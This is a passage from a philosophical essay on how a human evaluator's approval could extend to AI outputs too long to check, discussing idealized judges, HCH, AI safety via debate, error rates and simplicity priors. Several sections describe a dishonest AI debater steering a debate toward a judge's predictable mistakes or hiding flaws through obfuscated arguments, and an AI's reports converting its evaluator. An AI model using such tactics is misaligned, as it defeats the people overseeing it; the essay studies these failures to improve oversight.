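A positive score means she leans towards approval, and a negative score means she leans towards rejection. At full weight, the town fact adds 4 to the score and the farm fact subtracts 4. She gives a fact half weight if it goes against her current leaning, and full weight otherwise.

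| Order of learning | Score after first fact | Score after second fact | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town fact, then farm fact | +4 | 4 − 2 = +2 | approve |
| Farm fact, then town fact | −4 | −4 + 2 = −2 | reject |

Both verdicts are stable. If she learned the town fact first and reviews the facts again from the beginning, she still leans towards approval, so the town fact counts for 4 and the farm fact for 2, and she gets +2 again. If she learned the farm fact first, she gets −2 however often she reviews the facts. The two versions of her know the same things about the plan but disagree permanently.

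The ideal engineer might not regard the half weight as a bias. After hearing about the flood, she may have adopted the principle that protecting lives comes first and that the farmers should receive compensation. After hearing about the farms, she may have adopted the principle that no one should lose their home for another person's benefit. Each principle gives her a reason to discount the other fact. Requiring her to give both facts full weight would rule out this reasoning, which is a judgement about how to weigh reasons and not just the removal of an error. It would also leave her at 0 in either order, with no verdict.

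Order doesn't always matter in this model. If the town fact were worth 9 and the farm fact still 4, learning the farm fact first would give −4 + 4.5 = +0.5. She would now lean towards approval, and a review would take her to 9 − 2 = +7, the same score as the other order gives. With these rules, the two orders produce opposite verdicts only when the stronger fact is less than twice as strong as the weaker one. So idealization could still settle questions where one side is much stronger, even if it leaves close ones open.

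### What chooses between idealizations?

Besides order, I would have to specify things such as whom the engineer talks to, which abilities she gains, and when she stops thinking. If these choices lead to different verdicts, something has to determine which idealization counts. Even philosophers who are otherwise attracted to the view face this difficulty.

Even full information can leave more than one verdict possible. It is the most likely candidate for an idealization that is best whatever the engineer thinks of it, because a person who has it can't be missing any fact. But the example above gave her both facts and still left two verdicts. Further requirements, such as empathy or calm, might exclude one of them, but we would then need a reason for including those traits, since an angry person may notice an injustice that a calm one overlooks.

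The engineer could choose the idealization herself, as she is now. Yudkowsky's proposal includes something like this, in which wishes are "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Choosing gives her some control over the result, but she may never have thought about how she would like to be idealized, or may be torn about it. She could also choose badly. For example, she might trust a procedure in which she reads everything the AI system recommends, without knowing that this reading would persuade her to ignore all other sources.

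We can't rule out that procedure by saying that the engineer wouldn't choose it if she were better informed. That asks an idealized engineer to choose the idealization, and we would first have to say how to idealize *her*. Requiring that the engineer endorse the procedure at the end of it isn't enough either, because an engineer whom the AI system's reports have converted will probably be grateful for having read them.

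This is similar to the regress of interpretations, in which every explanation of a rule uses words that need explaining. Here, every procedure for improving a judgement rests on choices that a further procedure could review. In practice we have to stop somewhere. But if the idealized verdict is meant to be the final standard rather than a good guess, it is hard to say why the evaluator should think for one century and not two.

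### Humans aligned with ants

The idealized engineer has so far been recognisably human. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers a far larger gap between the evaluator and the AI, where the AI would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to ants. We can't give examples of options that no human could think of, so Conitzer imagines that ants have managed to align humans with the ants' interests, and tells the story through invented memoirs by those humans.

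In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They are content with these tasks and never develop science, so when a disease kills the ants, they don't know what to do. In the second, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the ants. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they can't form the concept of an anteater farm.

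Later memoirs describe safer arrangements. Humans who may only give the ants information can tell them where to find food but can't explain infection to them. Humans who may act only in ways the ants would recognise can lead a sick ant away from the colony but can't use a fungicide. These restrictions resemble the short-and-correct rule, which allows approval only of what the engineer can check and so loses most of the benefit.

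The seventh memoir describes an attempt at idealization. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies what the ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. The Council has concluded that the ants would probably want some of them to travel close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for the travellers and they can watch other colonies develop quickly. An engineer therefore builds spaceships for ants. The Council was divided, and there are many competing theories of how to interpret the ants.

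Conitzer doubts that the Council's question is meaningful, because an ant that could understand relativity would have to be very different from a real ant. The Council might give up and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain. But that would be the humans' opinion of what is good for ants, not something they had learned from the ants' own concepts and wishes.

Yudkowsky would call this a case of great distance, and it is the clearest example of how idealizing an evaluator can turn it into a different one. But it may exaggerate the human situation, since people, unlike ants, can learn physics and ask an AI system to explain itself. Conitzer considers the possibility that humans could follow a superintelligent system's reasoning with enough time and help, but sees no good reason to be confident that we would grasp everything important. The idealized engineer needs only patience and a better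 memory to judge a report on a dam, but we may be closer to the ants when choosing between futures that we lack the concepts to describe.

### Agreement among idealizations

So far I have assumed that different idealizations lead to different verdicts, but perhaps most lead to the same one. Versions of the engineer who learned the facts in different orders, thought for different lengths of time and consulted different colleagues might all reject report 10. Then it wouldn't matter which version we chose, and the details that Lewis's and Firth's theories leave unspecified would be less of a problem.

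Whether this happens is partly an empirical question, and nobody can run the full experiment. It is very plausible for report 10, because every version of the engineer who checks page 2,311 will find the same mistake, but much less plausible for the farmland plan. Ben-Moshe cites Thomas Carson's suggestion that ideal observers might agree about some moral questions and not others, in which case only the questions they agree on would have objective answers. An idealized evaluator could likewise fix part of the extension and leave the rest indeterminate.

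A system could then act only where the idealizations agree, as Yudkowsky proposed. Even if the idealized engineers would choose different plans for the valley, none would drown the town for no reason, so the system could safely rule that out. Similarly, people who can't agree on a voting procedure can still agree to reject one that makes everybody worse off.

But we still have to decide whose agreement counts. If the list includes an engineer whom someone brainwashed into loving floods, there may be no agreement about anything. If we leave her out, we need a reason to say that she was brainwashed and the others were educated. The reason is easy to find in this extreme case, but harder to find if she changed her mind after reading a brilliant and one-sided book. Restraint can also do harm. If the operators have to set a water level before the next storm, leaving it where it is will help some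 people and harm others, just as changing it would.

If we aren't sure that idealized evaluators agree, the case for deferring to them is stronger on questions where we have no firm view. If they do agree, we learn the right answer, and if they don't, there was no right answer to miss. But an engineer who is already firmly convinced that no town should be sacrificed for farmland would lose something she cares about if she deferred to a procedure that happened to change her mind.

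### The idealized verdict as evidence

Most of these difficulties arise because the idealized verdict is supposed to *make* an output good, and they are less serious if the verdict is only evidence that the output is good. David Enoch argued in 2005 that getting better evidence is also the more natural reason to idealize anything. We put a fresh battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch with a working battery is more likely to show it correctly. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong and there would be no point in replacing it. Similarly, if the engineer's approval made a report correct, it would be unclear why we should want her to be rested and well informed when she gives it.

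A defender of idealization can reply that people care about being well informed for other reasons, and that we do ask what we would think if we knew more. Lewis's formula needn't describe a measuring device. But for dam reports, Enoch's explanation is hard to improve on. We want the engineer to have more time because she would then be more likely to notice errors that exist whether or not she notices them.

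Railton's account has some of this structure too. He says that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances give him an interest in clear liquids, and that this interest explains why Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them. Lonnie-Plus's desire doesn't create the interest. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to a perfectly informed physicist who gives a one-in-five chance to some event in a sample of uranium, based on the laws of physics and the state of the sample. The physicist's opinion doesn't affect the uranium.

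On this reading, a developer only has to find conditions that make the evaluator more reliable, not the one true idealization. Researchers can partly test whether conditions do this by planting errors in reports and seeing whether she finds them. Several idealizations can be useful at once, and a disagreement between them is a reason to look for the fault. No evaluator has to be the final standard, so it doesn't matter that a better one can always be imagined.

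The drawback is that something other than the evaluator's approval must now determine which verdicts are correct. For report 10, it is the state of the dam, the rules of arithmetic, and the engineer's commitment to getting them right. For the farmland plan, it would have to be a fact about how much a town's safety is worth compared with 300 years of farming. If there is such a fact, the verdict of a well-informed and impartial engineer may be good evidence of it. If there isn't, her verdict is one more opinion about the plan, and the people in the valley would have to decide how much it should count.

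## Can the extension be built from steps people can check?

The engineer can check any one of the 10,000 calculations in report 10, but not the whole report. The correct verdict on a long report could be the one she would reach by repeating the steps she already uses on short reports, as many times as it takes. That would extend her approval without requiring us to imagine a better engineer. Blackburn makes the same suggestion about sums too large to finish.

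### Column addition

To add 68 and 57 on paper, you start with the units. You add 8 and 7 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1. In the next column, 6, 5 and the carried 1 make 12, so the answer is 125. In every step, you take one digit from each number and a carry of 0 or 1, write down a digit, and carry 0 or 1 to the next column. Each digit has ten possible values and the carry has two, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 different steps. You had probably done nearly all of them by the end of primary school.

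These 200 small results determine the sum of any two whole numbers, including numbers with more digits than there are atoms to write them with. This is a good answer to the objection that your dispositions are finite. It also weakens Boghossian's reply that you would need a far bigger memory, because you only handle two digits and a carry at a time. You would still need a much longer life, but another person could take over at any column, and nobody who did would need an ability that you lack.

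The engineer checks a short report by redoing each calculation, and rejects the report if one is wrong. If she or a relay of engineers like her did the same with report 10, they would reach the mistake on page 2,311 and reject the report. So her method favours the correctness rule, even though she would approve report 10 if she only read it.

### The sceptic at each step

Kripke's sceptic can raise the same doubt about column addition. Perhaps you have always followed a variant of it in which 3 and 5 make 8 in the first thousand columns and 0 in every later one. If you have never added numbers with more than a thousand digits, all your work fits both procedures. The list of 200 steps doesn't settle which one you followed, because it mentions digits and carries but not positions, and the sceptic is suggesting that position matters.

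Blackburn thinks this reply is only a doubt about dispositions in general. A glass might be "shmittle", meaning it breaks when struck except on some unobserved occasions. If we accept that glasses are brittle and not shmittle, we should also accept that you are disposed to add 3 and 5 in the ordinary way wherever they occur. This is a fair response to someone who accepts dispositions and objects only that they don't extend to large numbers.

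The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different objection, that Blackburn has assumed what he needs to show. Using a procedure already involves following a rule, and the sceptic is asking whether you follow any. Blackburn could describe the steps without mentioning procedures, by saying only that you write 8 when you see a 3 and a 5. But then the problem of error returns, because someone who always forgets to carry also takes regular steps, and describing them doesn't show that they are wrong. Blackburn himself says that dispositions can supply a standard for selecting the function you mean, but concedes that they don't supply "an account of what it is to be faithful to a previous rule".

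So repeated steps don't refute the general sceptic. A developer can set that sceptic aside, just as people keep giving instructions to dam keepers despite the same doubt. But the developer still has a problem, because even if every small verdict is settled, something has to determine how the verdicts combine.

Suppose the engineer approves a calculation exactly when it is right. She might approve a report only if *all* its calculations are right, or if at least 99.9% of them are. Both rules give the same verdict on any report with fewer than 1,000 calculations, because a single mistake takes it below 99.9%. If all the short reports are below that length, her verdicts on them fit both rules. But report 10 has one mistake in its 10,000 calculations, so it passes only under the 99.9% rule. She could reasonably use that rule, since many mistakes in a long report are harmless.

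### People consulting copies of themselves

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano imagines a person named Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He considered it his best precise definition of "a human's enlightened judgment", though one with plenty of problems.

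With such a machine, the engineer could divide report 10 into ten parts and ask about each. The copies could each divide their part into ten again, and after four rounds there would be 10,000 parts with one calculation in each. The copy given the wrong calculation would report the error, and the copies above would pass this on to the engineer. Unlike the idealized engineers of the previous section, none of the 11,111 people involved would be cleverer or better informed than she is at the start.

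A reader asked Christiano what the process could achieve with ten levels if each person thought for one day and asked ten questions. That comes to about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years. Christiano guessed that it might be enough to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, but said most people were less optimistic. The reader answered that a day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus. Researchers call the general approach *factored cognition*. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes it as a person dividing a difficult task into subtasks that each take people a manageable time to solve.

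HCH gives a definite verdict only if the dividing stops somewhere. Suppose the engineer passes on the question "Is this report sound?" unchanged and repeats whatever the machine answers. If the machine answers yes, so does she, and the machine has imitated her perfectly. The same is true if it answers no, so both answers satisfy the definition, which gives no reason to prefer one. Christiano accepts that HCH has several solutions in such cases and that ruling out the bad ones would take further work. A reader suggested one bad solution, an answer that brainwashes whoever receives it into giving the same answer. The obvious remedy for endless passing-on is to let Hugh ask only questions smaller than the one he received, but then someone has to define what makes a question smaller.

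### Debate before a human judge

Dividing a report into 10,000 parts takes a lot of work if only one part is wrong. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having AI systems find the part that matters. Two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In a debate about report 10, one system could point to the calculation on page 2,311, and the engineer would have to redo only that calculation.

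Debate can also locate an error in a total that the judge couldn't work out. In an example adapted from Irving and colleagues, an AI system called Alice claims there are seven prime numbers up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice must say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and her opponent, Bob, chooses the half where her figure is wrong. They repeat this until a single number remains.

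| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Alice's figures for the halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 1 for 9, 0 for 10 | 9 |

The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the error elsewhere, but her two figures must add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one of the halves is too. A range of a billion numbers would take only about 30 rounds. The verdict on an output no one can check is then defined as the one a debate would reach if both systems played as well as possible. That verdict depends only on how the judge would decide small questions.

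Irving and colleagues analyzed an idealized form of debate in which a fast algorithm replaces the human judge. "Fast" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. They proved that with perfect debaters, such a judge can answer every question in the class PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, even if the computation takes exponentially many steps. Without debate, a fast judge that can only check an answer and its supporting evidence is limited to the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

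The judge may also have to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses debates in which one system writes out every step of a computation and the other points out an incorrect step. For a circuit of about a million simple logical operations, the judge needs to read only 23 bits, of which 20 locate the disputed operation and three are for checking it.

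### How small errors add up

The judges in these theorems never get a small question wrong, but people do. Suppose the engineer gets each step right 99.9% of the time and her mistakes are independent. Her chance of getting all 1,000 steps right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. One way to correct errors is to have three people do each step and accept the majority answer, which lowers the error rate per step from one in a thousand to about three in a million.

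| Number of steps | All right, each done once | All right, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99.97% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 97% |

The improvement depends on the three people making different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the best three-member jury of AI judges in one test was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single judge, because the leading judges shared most of their mistakes. In HCH, exact copies of the engineer given the same question in the same circumstances would all make the same mistake, so asking three would be no better than asking one.

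Debate helps by reducing the number of steps a person has to judge. In a 30-round debate about prime numbers, a judge who is right 99.9% of the time would make no mistakes about 97% of the time. But this assumes mistakes occur at random. If a dishonest debater can predict which question in a thousand the judge will get wrong, it can choose its claims so that the debate ends on that question.

Human judges are also much less reliable than 99.9% on unfamiliar subjects. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a short debate between two AI systems raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single system argued for one answer instead, accuracy didn't improve. This is evidence for debate,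 but guessing would have been right half the time. The debates were only three turns long, and people might do better with longer ones or with questions broken into smaller parts.

### Flaws that no one can find

Debate works on report 10 only if the honest debater can find the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how a dishonest debater can prevent this. Suppose x is the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long, and Alice claims that x is prime. Bob can quickly test that x isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method would find them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which, so he will probably challenge a true one and lose. Researchers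 call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it has come up in experiments as well as in theory.

In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, Bob gives each of Alice's claims a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then has to pick a claim and say whether his probability is too high or too low. Suppose she makes 100 claims, one of them is false, and neither system knows which. Bob gives each claim a 99% chance of being true. The claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's figure is off by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing.

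With this protocol, an honest Bob can on average defeat a dishonest Alice without needing much more computing power than she has. The drawback is that an honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, which means that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. (The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error about stability, which three of the authors later found and corrected.)

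*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a later protocol that makes the requirement easier to see. Suppose a claim counts as justified if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is unjustified, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob then has about a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of the 66 at random, and 20 random checks would almost certainly be enough. But if Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, the result changes if even one of them doesn't, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The new protocol therefore lets Bob object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses.

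This protocol's guarantee covers every individual question, while the 2025 guarantee held only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it uses only people's answers to questions, with no information about how they arrive at those answers.

A correct dam report may still fail the test. If its conclusion depends on all 10,000 calculations being right, a small doubt about each one adds up to a very large doubt about the dam, and a debate would save no work over checking everything. Engineers can avoid this by using safety margins and independent tests, so that the conclusion still holds if there are a few mistakes.

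### Judgements that don't divide

The combined verdict also has to be the one we wanted. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that research on supervising powerful AI assumes that people's true preferences are a function that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. Counting the primes below a billion fits that description, but it is unclear whether any such function exists for the plan that trades flood protection against farmland. Li and colleagues similarly assume that everyone agrees at the start on how to combine the answers to small questions, but people in the valley may disagree about exactly that.

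Dividing the question can produce a verdict that nobody would have reached by considering it whole. In the earlier example, the engineer gave half weight to a fact that went against her current leaning, so her verdict depended on whether she learned about the town or the farms first. Suppose she instead asks one copy of herself about the town and another about the farms. Neither copy has a leaning when it hears its fact, so they report +4 and −4, which total 0. Dividing the question removed the interaction between the facts, which may have been a bias or the judgement itself.

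Irving and colleagues similarly worry that debate may not handle several lines of evidence perfectly in general, though it does when they combine by a simple operation such as addition. They also point out that people often reason with concepts they can't define precisely, and that an argument may rely on a concept the judge doesn't have. An engineer who lacks the concept of a new structural risk doesn't gain it by consulting copies of herself, although she and her copies might develop it over many days of work.

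A report can calculate the wrong thing even if every step is correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines cases where an AI solves a scientific problem with a shortcut, such as finding a number by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, when the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. These solutions can be free of errors, and a program that looked for wrong steps detected the shortcuts poorly. In the same way, all 10,000 calculations in a dam report might be correct but cover only the strength of the wall and not the ground under it.

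### What a formal proof has that a plan lacks

In mathematics, checking small steps can settle large questions. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, about concepts the judge has never studied. Suppose both sides agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who doesn't know these terms can still see that the free functor must be unique. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about relying on people for this, but a computer program can check such steps too.

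A much larger case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) the day after its release, following several independent checks. A person who checked every line with 99.9% accuracy would misjudge about 17,000 of them.

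One invalid step could ruin the proof. That would be a serious problem for a human judge, who can get tired, but the program applies the same fixed rules to every line. Whether a step is valid depends only on those rules and the earlier results it uses, so there are no competing considerations to weigh. Hardware can fail, as Kripke says of all machines, but people can repeat the check on other computers.

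Mathematicians also agreed beforehand that a theorem is proved if every step is valid. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, but the statement is far shorter than the proof. The program therefore made more outputs checkable, including a proof nobody could read in full, and nobody had to choose between rival extensions of mathematicians' approval.

New information can't make a valid proof invalid, but it can show that a plan is bad. If someone discovers a geological fault under the dam, the plan may be a bad one even if every statement in it is still true. A program could check that the plan keeps the water below a certain level in a million simulated floods, but not that these were the right floods to simulate, because there is no agreed list of rules for deciding when a planner has considered enough.

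A program also couldn't work out how many fields a life is worth. If the people in the valley chose a number, the program could apply it without error to every plan. But their past decisions might fit both 10 fields and 20, and a plan that floods 15 fields to save one life would be approved at 20 but rejected at 10.

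## Is the simplest or most natural rule the correct one?

Quus switches rules at 57, and the sceptic's variant of column addition switches after a thousand columns. Ordinary addition never switches, and many people would say this is why you meant addition. Kripke treats simplicity only as a guide to which hypothesis about your meaning is true, but perhaps addition's greater uniformity is part of what *makes* it the function you meant. If so, the simplest or most uniform rule that fits the engineer's verdicts on short reports might determine how her approval extends to long ones.

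### Natural properties

David Lewis gave the best-known answer of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, Lewis held that every set of possible things has a matching property, however arbitrary the set. Green things therefore share a property, and so do grue things. But he held that some properties are more *natural* than others, because the things that have them are genuinely alike. Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness* illustrates this with negative charge, which Lewis would rank far above the property of having a negative charge or belonging to a spoon. Most everyday properties lie between the perfectly natural and the absurd. One way to rank them is by how long their definitions would be in terms of the fundamental properties of physics.

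Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, uses this distinction to explain how words refer to things. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that if an interpretation of our words only has to make our theories true, countless absurd interpretations would qualify. We can't exclude them by adding another sentence, because that sentence needs interpreting too. Lewis concludes that the missing constraint lies in the things we talk about, some of which are more *eligible* than others to be referred to. He compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Bruce is much more eligible because density and chemistry change abruptly where he ends, but not where the chunk ends.

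Addition is likewise a better candidate than quaddition. All instances of adding are alike, but quadding means adding *or*, for large numbers, answering 5, so Lewis calls it "worse by a disjunction". You could still intend to quadd, but you would have to say or think something that favoured it. Kripke's sceptic finds nothing in your mind that favours either rule, and Lewis answers that in that case you mean addition by default.

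Lewis doesn't mean that people happen to prefer natural properties, or that we should guess that they do. He means that naturalness is part of what it is for a thought to be about one thing and not another. This is a direct answer to Kripke, because naturalness is then part of the fact about what you meant, not just evidence for it. (How much of the theory of meaning Lewis really rested on naturalness is in dispute. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* gives four arguments against the usual interpretation.)

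Lewis's view gives a reason to exclude three of the eight extensions that fit the engineer's verdicts, because those three have only contrived descriptions. It also counts slightly against the short-and-correct rule, which has an extra condition. But the satisfaction rule, like the correctness rule, contains no disjunction and applies one test to every report.

### Regularity without the metaphysics

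James Shaw offered a plainer version in a 2023 book, which *Nordic Wittgenstein Review Symposium on James R. Shaw's Wittgenstein on Rules* (Bangu, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) discusses. Shaw starts from answers that you gave in good conditions, all to sums of small numbers. On this view, what makes it true that you mean addition is partly that you gave those answers and partly that addition is the most regular way to continue them. "Regular" has its everyday sense, so the view needs no ranking of properties. *Wittgensteinean notions of uniformity and Kripkensteinean skepticism* (Shaw, 2024) argues that Lewis's special properties are superfluous and even counterproductive. We don't use physics to find out what a child means by "plus", and a surprising discovery about which properties are fundamental wouldn't show that the child's sums were wrong.

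Shaw asks you to imagine learning that a brain injury has made you confuse "+" with "×", even in memory, and that your past answers fit multiplication. You would probably conclude that you used to mean multiplication by "+", and that 3,876 is the answer that fits your past use. So we sometimes let the pattern of someone's answers decide what they meant.

Oskari Kuusela objects that what counts as "the same" depends on the rule. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who adds 2 correctly up to 1000, continues with 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way, which is true by his own rule. Hannah Ginsborg adds that the sceptic can always suggest that you meant to go on in the "quame" way, which matches the same way for small numbers but means answering 5 for larger ones.

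Shaw replies that this is a demand to justify saying 125, whereas the naive view is only an account of what meaning addition consists in. The sceptic already accepts that addition is the more regular continuation. To deny that meaning follows the regular continuation, the sceptic would have to doubt that we know what we now mean by "meaning", which is close to assuming the conclusion. This is a reasonable defence against someone who says there is no fact about what you meant, but it won't satisfy anyone who, like Ginsborg, thinks the challenge was always about justification.

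The engineer's case is harder for Shaw than Kripke's is. Requiring regularity rules out a continuation that abruptly changes course, but neither the correctness rule nor the satisfaction rule does that, so the requirement eliminates neither. The same is true of Cantor's two ways to extend addition.

### What naturalness may fail to explain

Lewis's account faces objections even for addition. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Charge is natural because it helps explain why things resemble one another and obey laws, and addition doesn't seem to be natural in that way. We could instead call a function natural if it has a short definition, but the length of a definition depends on the language we write it in.

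A second objection concerns how you know what you mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke and Crispin Wright point out that you simply know, without looking for the best explanation of your past answers, and that other people normally take your word for it. If naturalness helps to fix what you mean, it is puzzling that you have this authority without having studied which properties are natural.

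Shaw's answer to a similar objection from Alexander Miller also helps Lewis. A Spanish speaker can say what "agua" means without testing the liquid in the river, even though the word means water partly because of the liquid that Spanish speakers have dealt with. The same liquid helps fix what the speaker is talking about when explaining the word, so the explanation matches the word without any inference. The objection matters less for approval anyway, because a developer does have to infer the engineer's standard from evidence, and the engineer's own opinion of how that standard applies to a new kind of risk may be little more than a guess.

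The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme argues that even if naturalness picks out the right function, it fails the normativity condition, because it doesn't show why you ought to answer as that function does. This objection is stronger when applied to approval. Even if correctness is more natural than satisfaction, the dam's operators should prefer correct reports because wrong ones could drown people, not because correctness is natural.

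Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, responds to a related challenge from Shamik Dasgupta. We can invent "shmatural" properties, which stand to natural ones as grue stands to green, and someone could value theories stated in shmatural terms just as we value theories stated in natural ones. Dasgupta asks why our preference is any better. Sider thinks a proper understanding of objectivity answers this. But even if natural terms make better theories, they may not make better standards of approval.

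The philosopher David Chalmers is interested in natural properties as "reference magnets" but sees little reason to believe that the world fixes what we mean largely independently of our minds. If Chalmers is right, naturalness can at most help choose between rules that already fit the engineer's thoughts about equally well.

### Simplicity in bits

Computer scientists can measure simplicity precisely without appealing to natural properties. The *description length* (or Kolmogorov complexity) of an object x in a programming language L, written K_L(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program in L that outputs a description of x. A string of a million zeros has a short program, while a string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. We can measure a rule the same way, by the length of the shortest program that specifies it.

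This length depends on the language. The *invariance theorem* limits how much it can vary between languages that can run any program. One can write an interpreter in a language M that runs programs written in L. Putting the interpreter in front of a program for L gives a program for M, so no object's description can grow by more than the interpreter's length. The same is true in the other direction. If c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters, then for every x

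|K_L(x) − K_M(x)| ≤ c.

The constant c doesn't depend on x. But suppose it is 100 bits, about a dozen characters of ordinary text, and that two rules fit all the engineer's verdicts:

| | Length in L | Length in M |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 500 bits | 560 bits |
| Rule B | 530 bits | 480 bits |
| Simpler rule | A, by 30 bits | B, by 80 bits |

Neither length has changed by more than 100 bits, yet the preference has reversed. A common way to turn lengths into probabilities is to halve a rule's probability for every extra bit. A learner using L would then consider A about a billion (2^30) times as probable as B, while a learner using M would consider B about 10^24 times as probable as A. In the worst case, A could grow by 100 bits to 600 and B could shrink by 100 bits to 430, so only a preference of more than 200 bits would be safe from reversal.

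For ordinary prediction, the choice of language matters less as data accumulates, because a wrong rule eventually makes enough mistakes to outweigh any fixed advantage the language gave it. But the correctness rule and the satisfaction rule never disagree about a checkable report, so the learner's odds between them stay where the language set them, however many reliable verdicts the engineer gives.

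No mathematical theorem determines which language we should use to measure simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the question of what makes a language reasonable a long-standing open problem. Lewis met the same difficulty with laws of nature. We can reduce any theory to the short axiom "everything is F" by inventing a word F that applies to everything in the possible worlds where the theory is true and to nothing in any other world. Lewis's remedy is to allow basic words only for perfectly natural properties. That would narrow the choice of language, but we couldn't then define naturalness in terms of simplicity, because our definition of simplicity would already depend on naturalness.

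### The simplest explanation of the engineer

Even with a reasonable language, the simplest account of a person can be absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a *reward function*, which specifies how much the person wants each action in each situation, together with a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour, with all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. They ask whether an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation can work out what the person wants.

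Any reward function fits the behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. That result isn't surprising, since a planner could ignore the reward function altogether. One would expect a preference for simplicity to remove such explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't. Here are four explanations of why the engineer signs the reports she signs:

- She wants to sign exactly those reports, and she always does what she most wants.
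- She wants to avoid signing exactly those reports, and she always does what she least wants.
- She doesn't want anything, and would behave this way whatever she wanted.
- She wants safe dams, but she misses some errors in long reports.

Suppose a complete description of her behaviour takes 10,000 bits. The first three explanations add only a few words to that description, so they might take 10,050. No explanation can be much shorter than 10,000 bits, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces her behaviour. The absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest possible.

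The fourth explanation needs additional information because it has to specify which of her verdicts are mistakes and exactly how each of her biases works. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasonable explanation is longer than the absurd ones but don't prove it. Part of their evidence is that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and even one person's view can differ between occasions.

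The first explanation is the simple dispositional view again. If the engineer wants to sign whatever she signs, approving report 10 isn't a mistake. A developer who relied on simplicity alone might adopt this view without noticing.

A fifth explanation is that she wants dams to collapse but is so bad at getting what she wants that she usually protects them. This reverses both her wants and her planning, which takes only a few more bits than the fourth explanation. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. We can't learn these from behaviour alone. People largely agree about one another's wants and mistakes, so they must already share some such assumptions.

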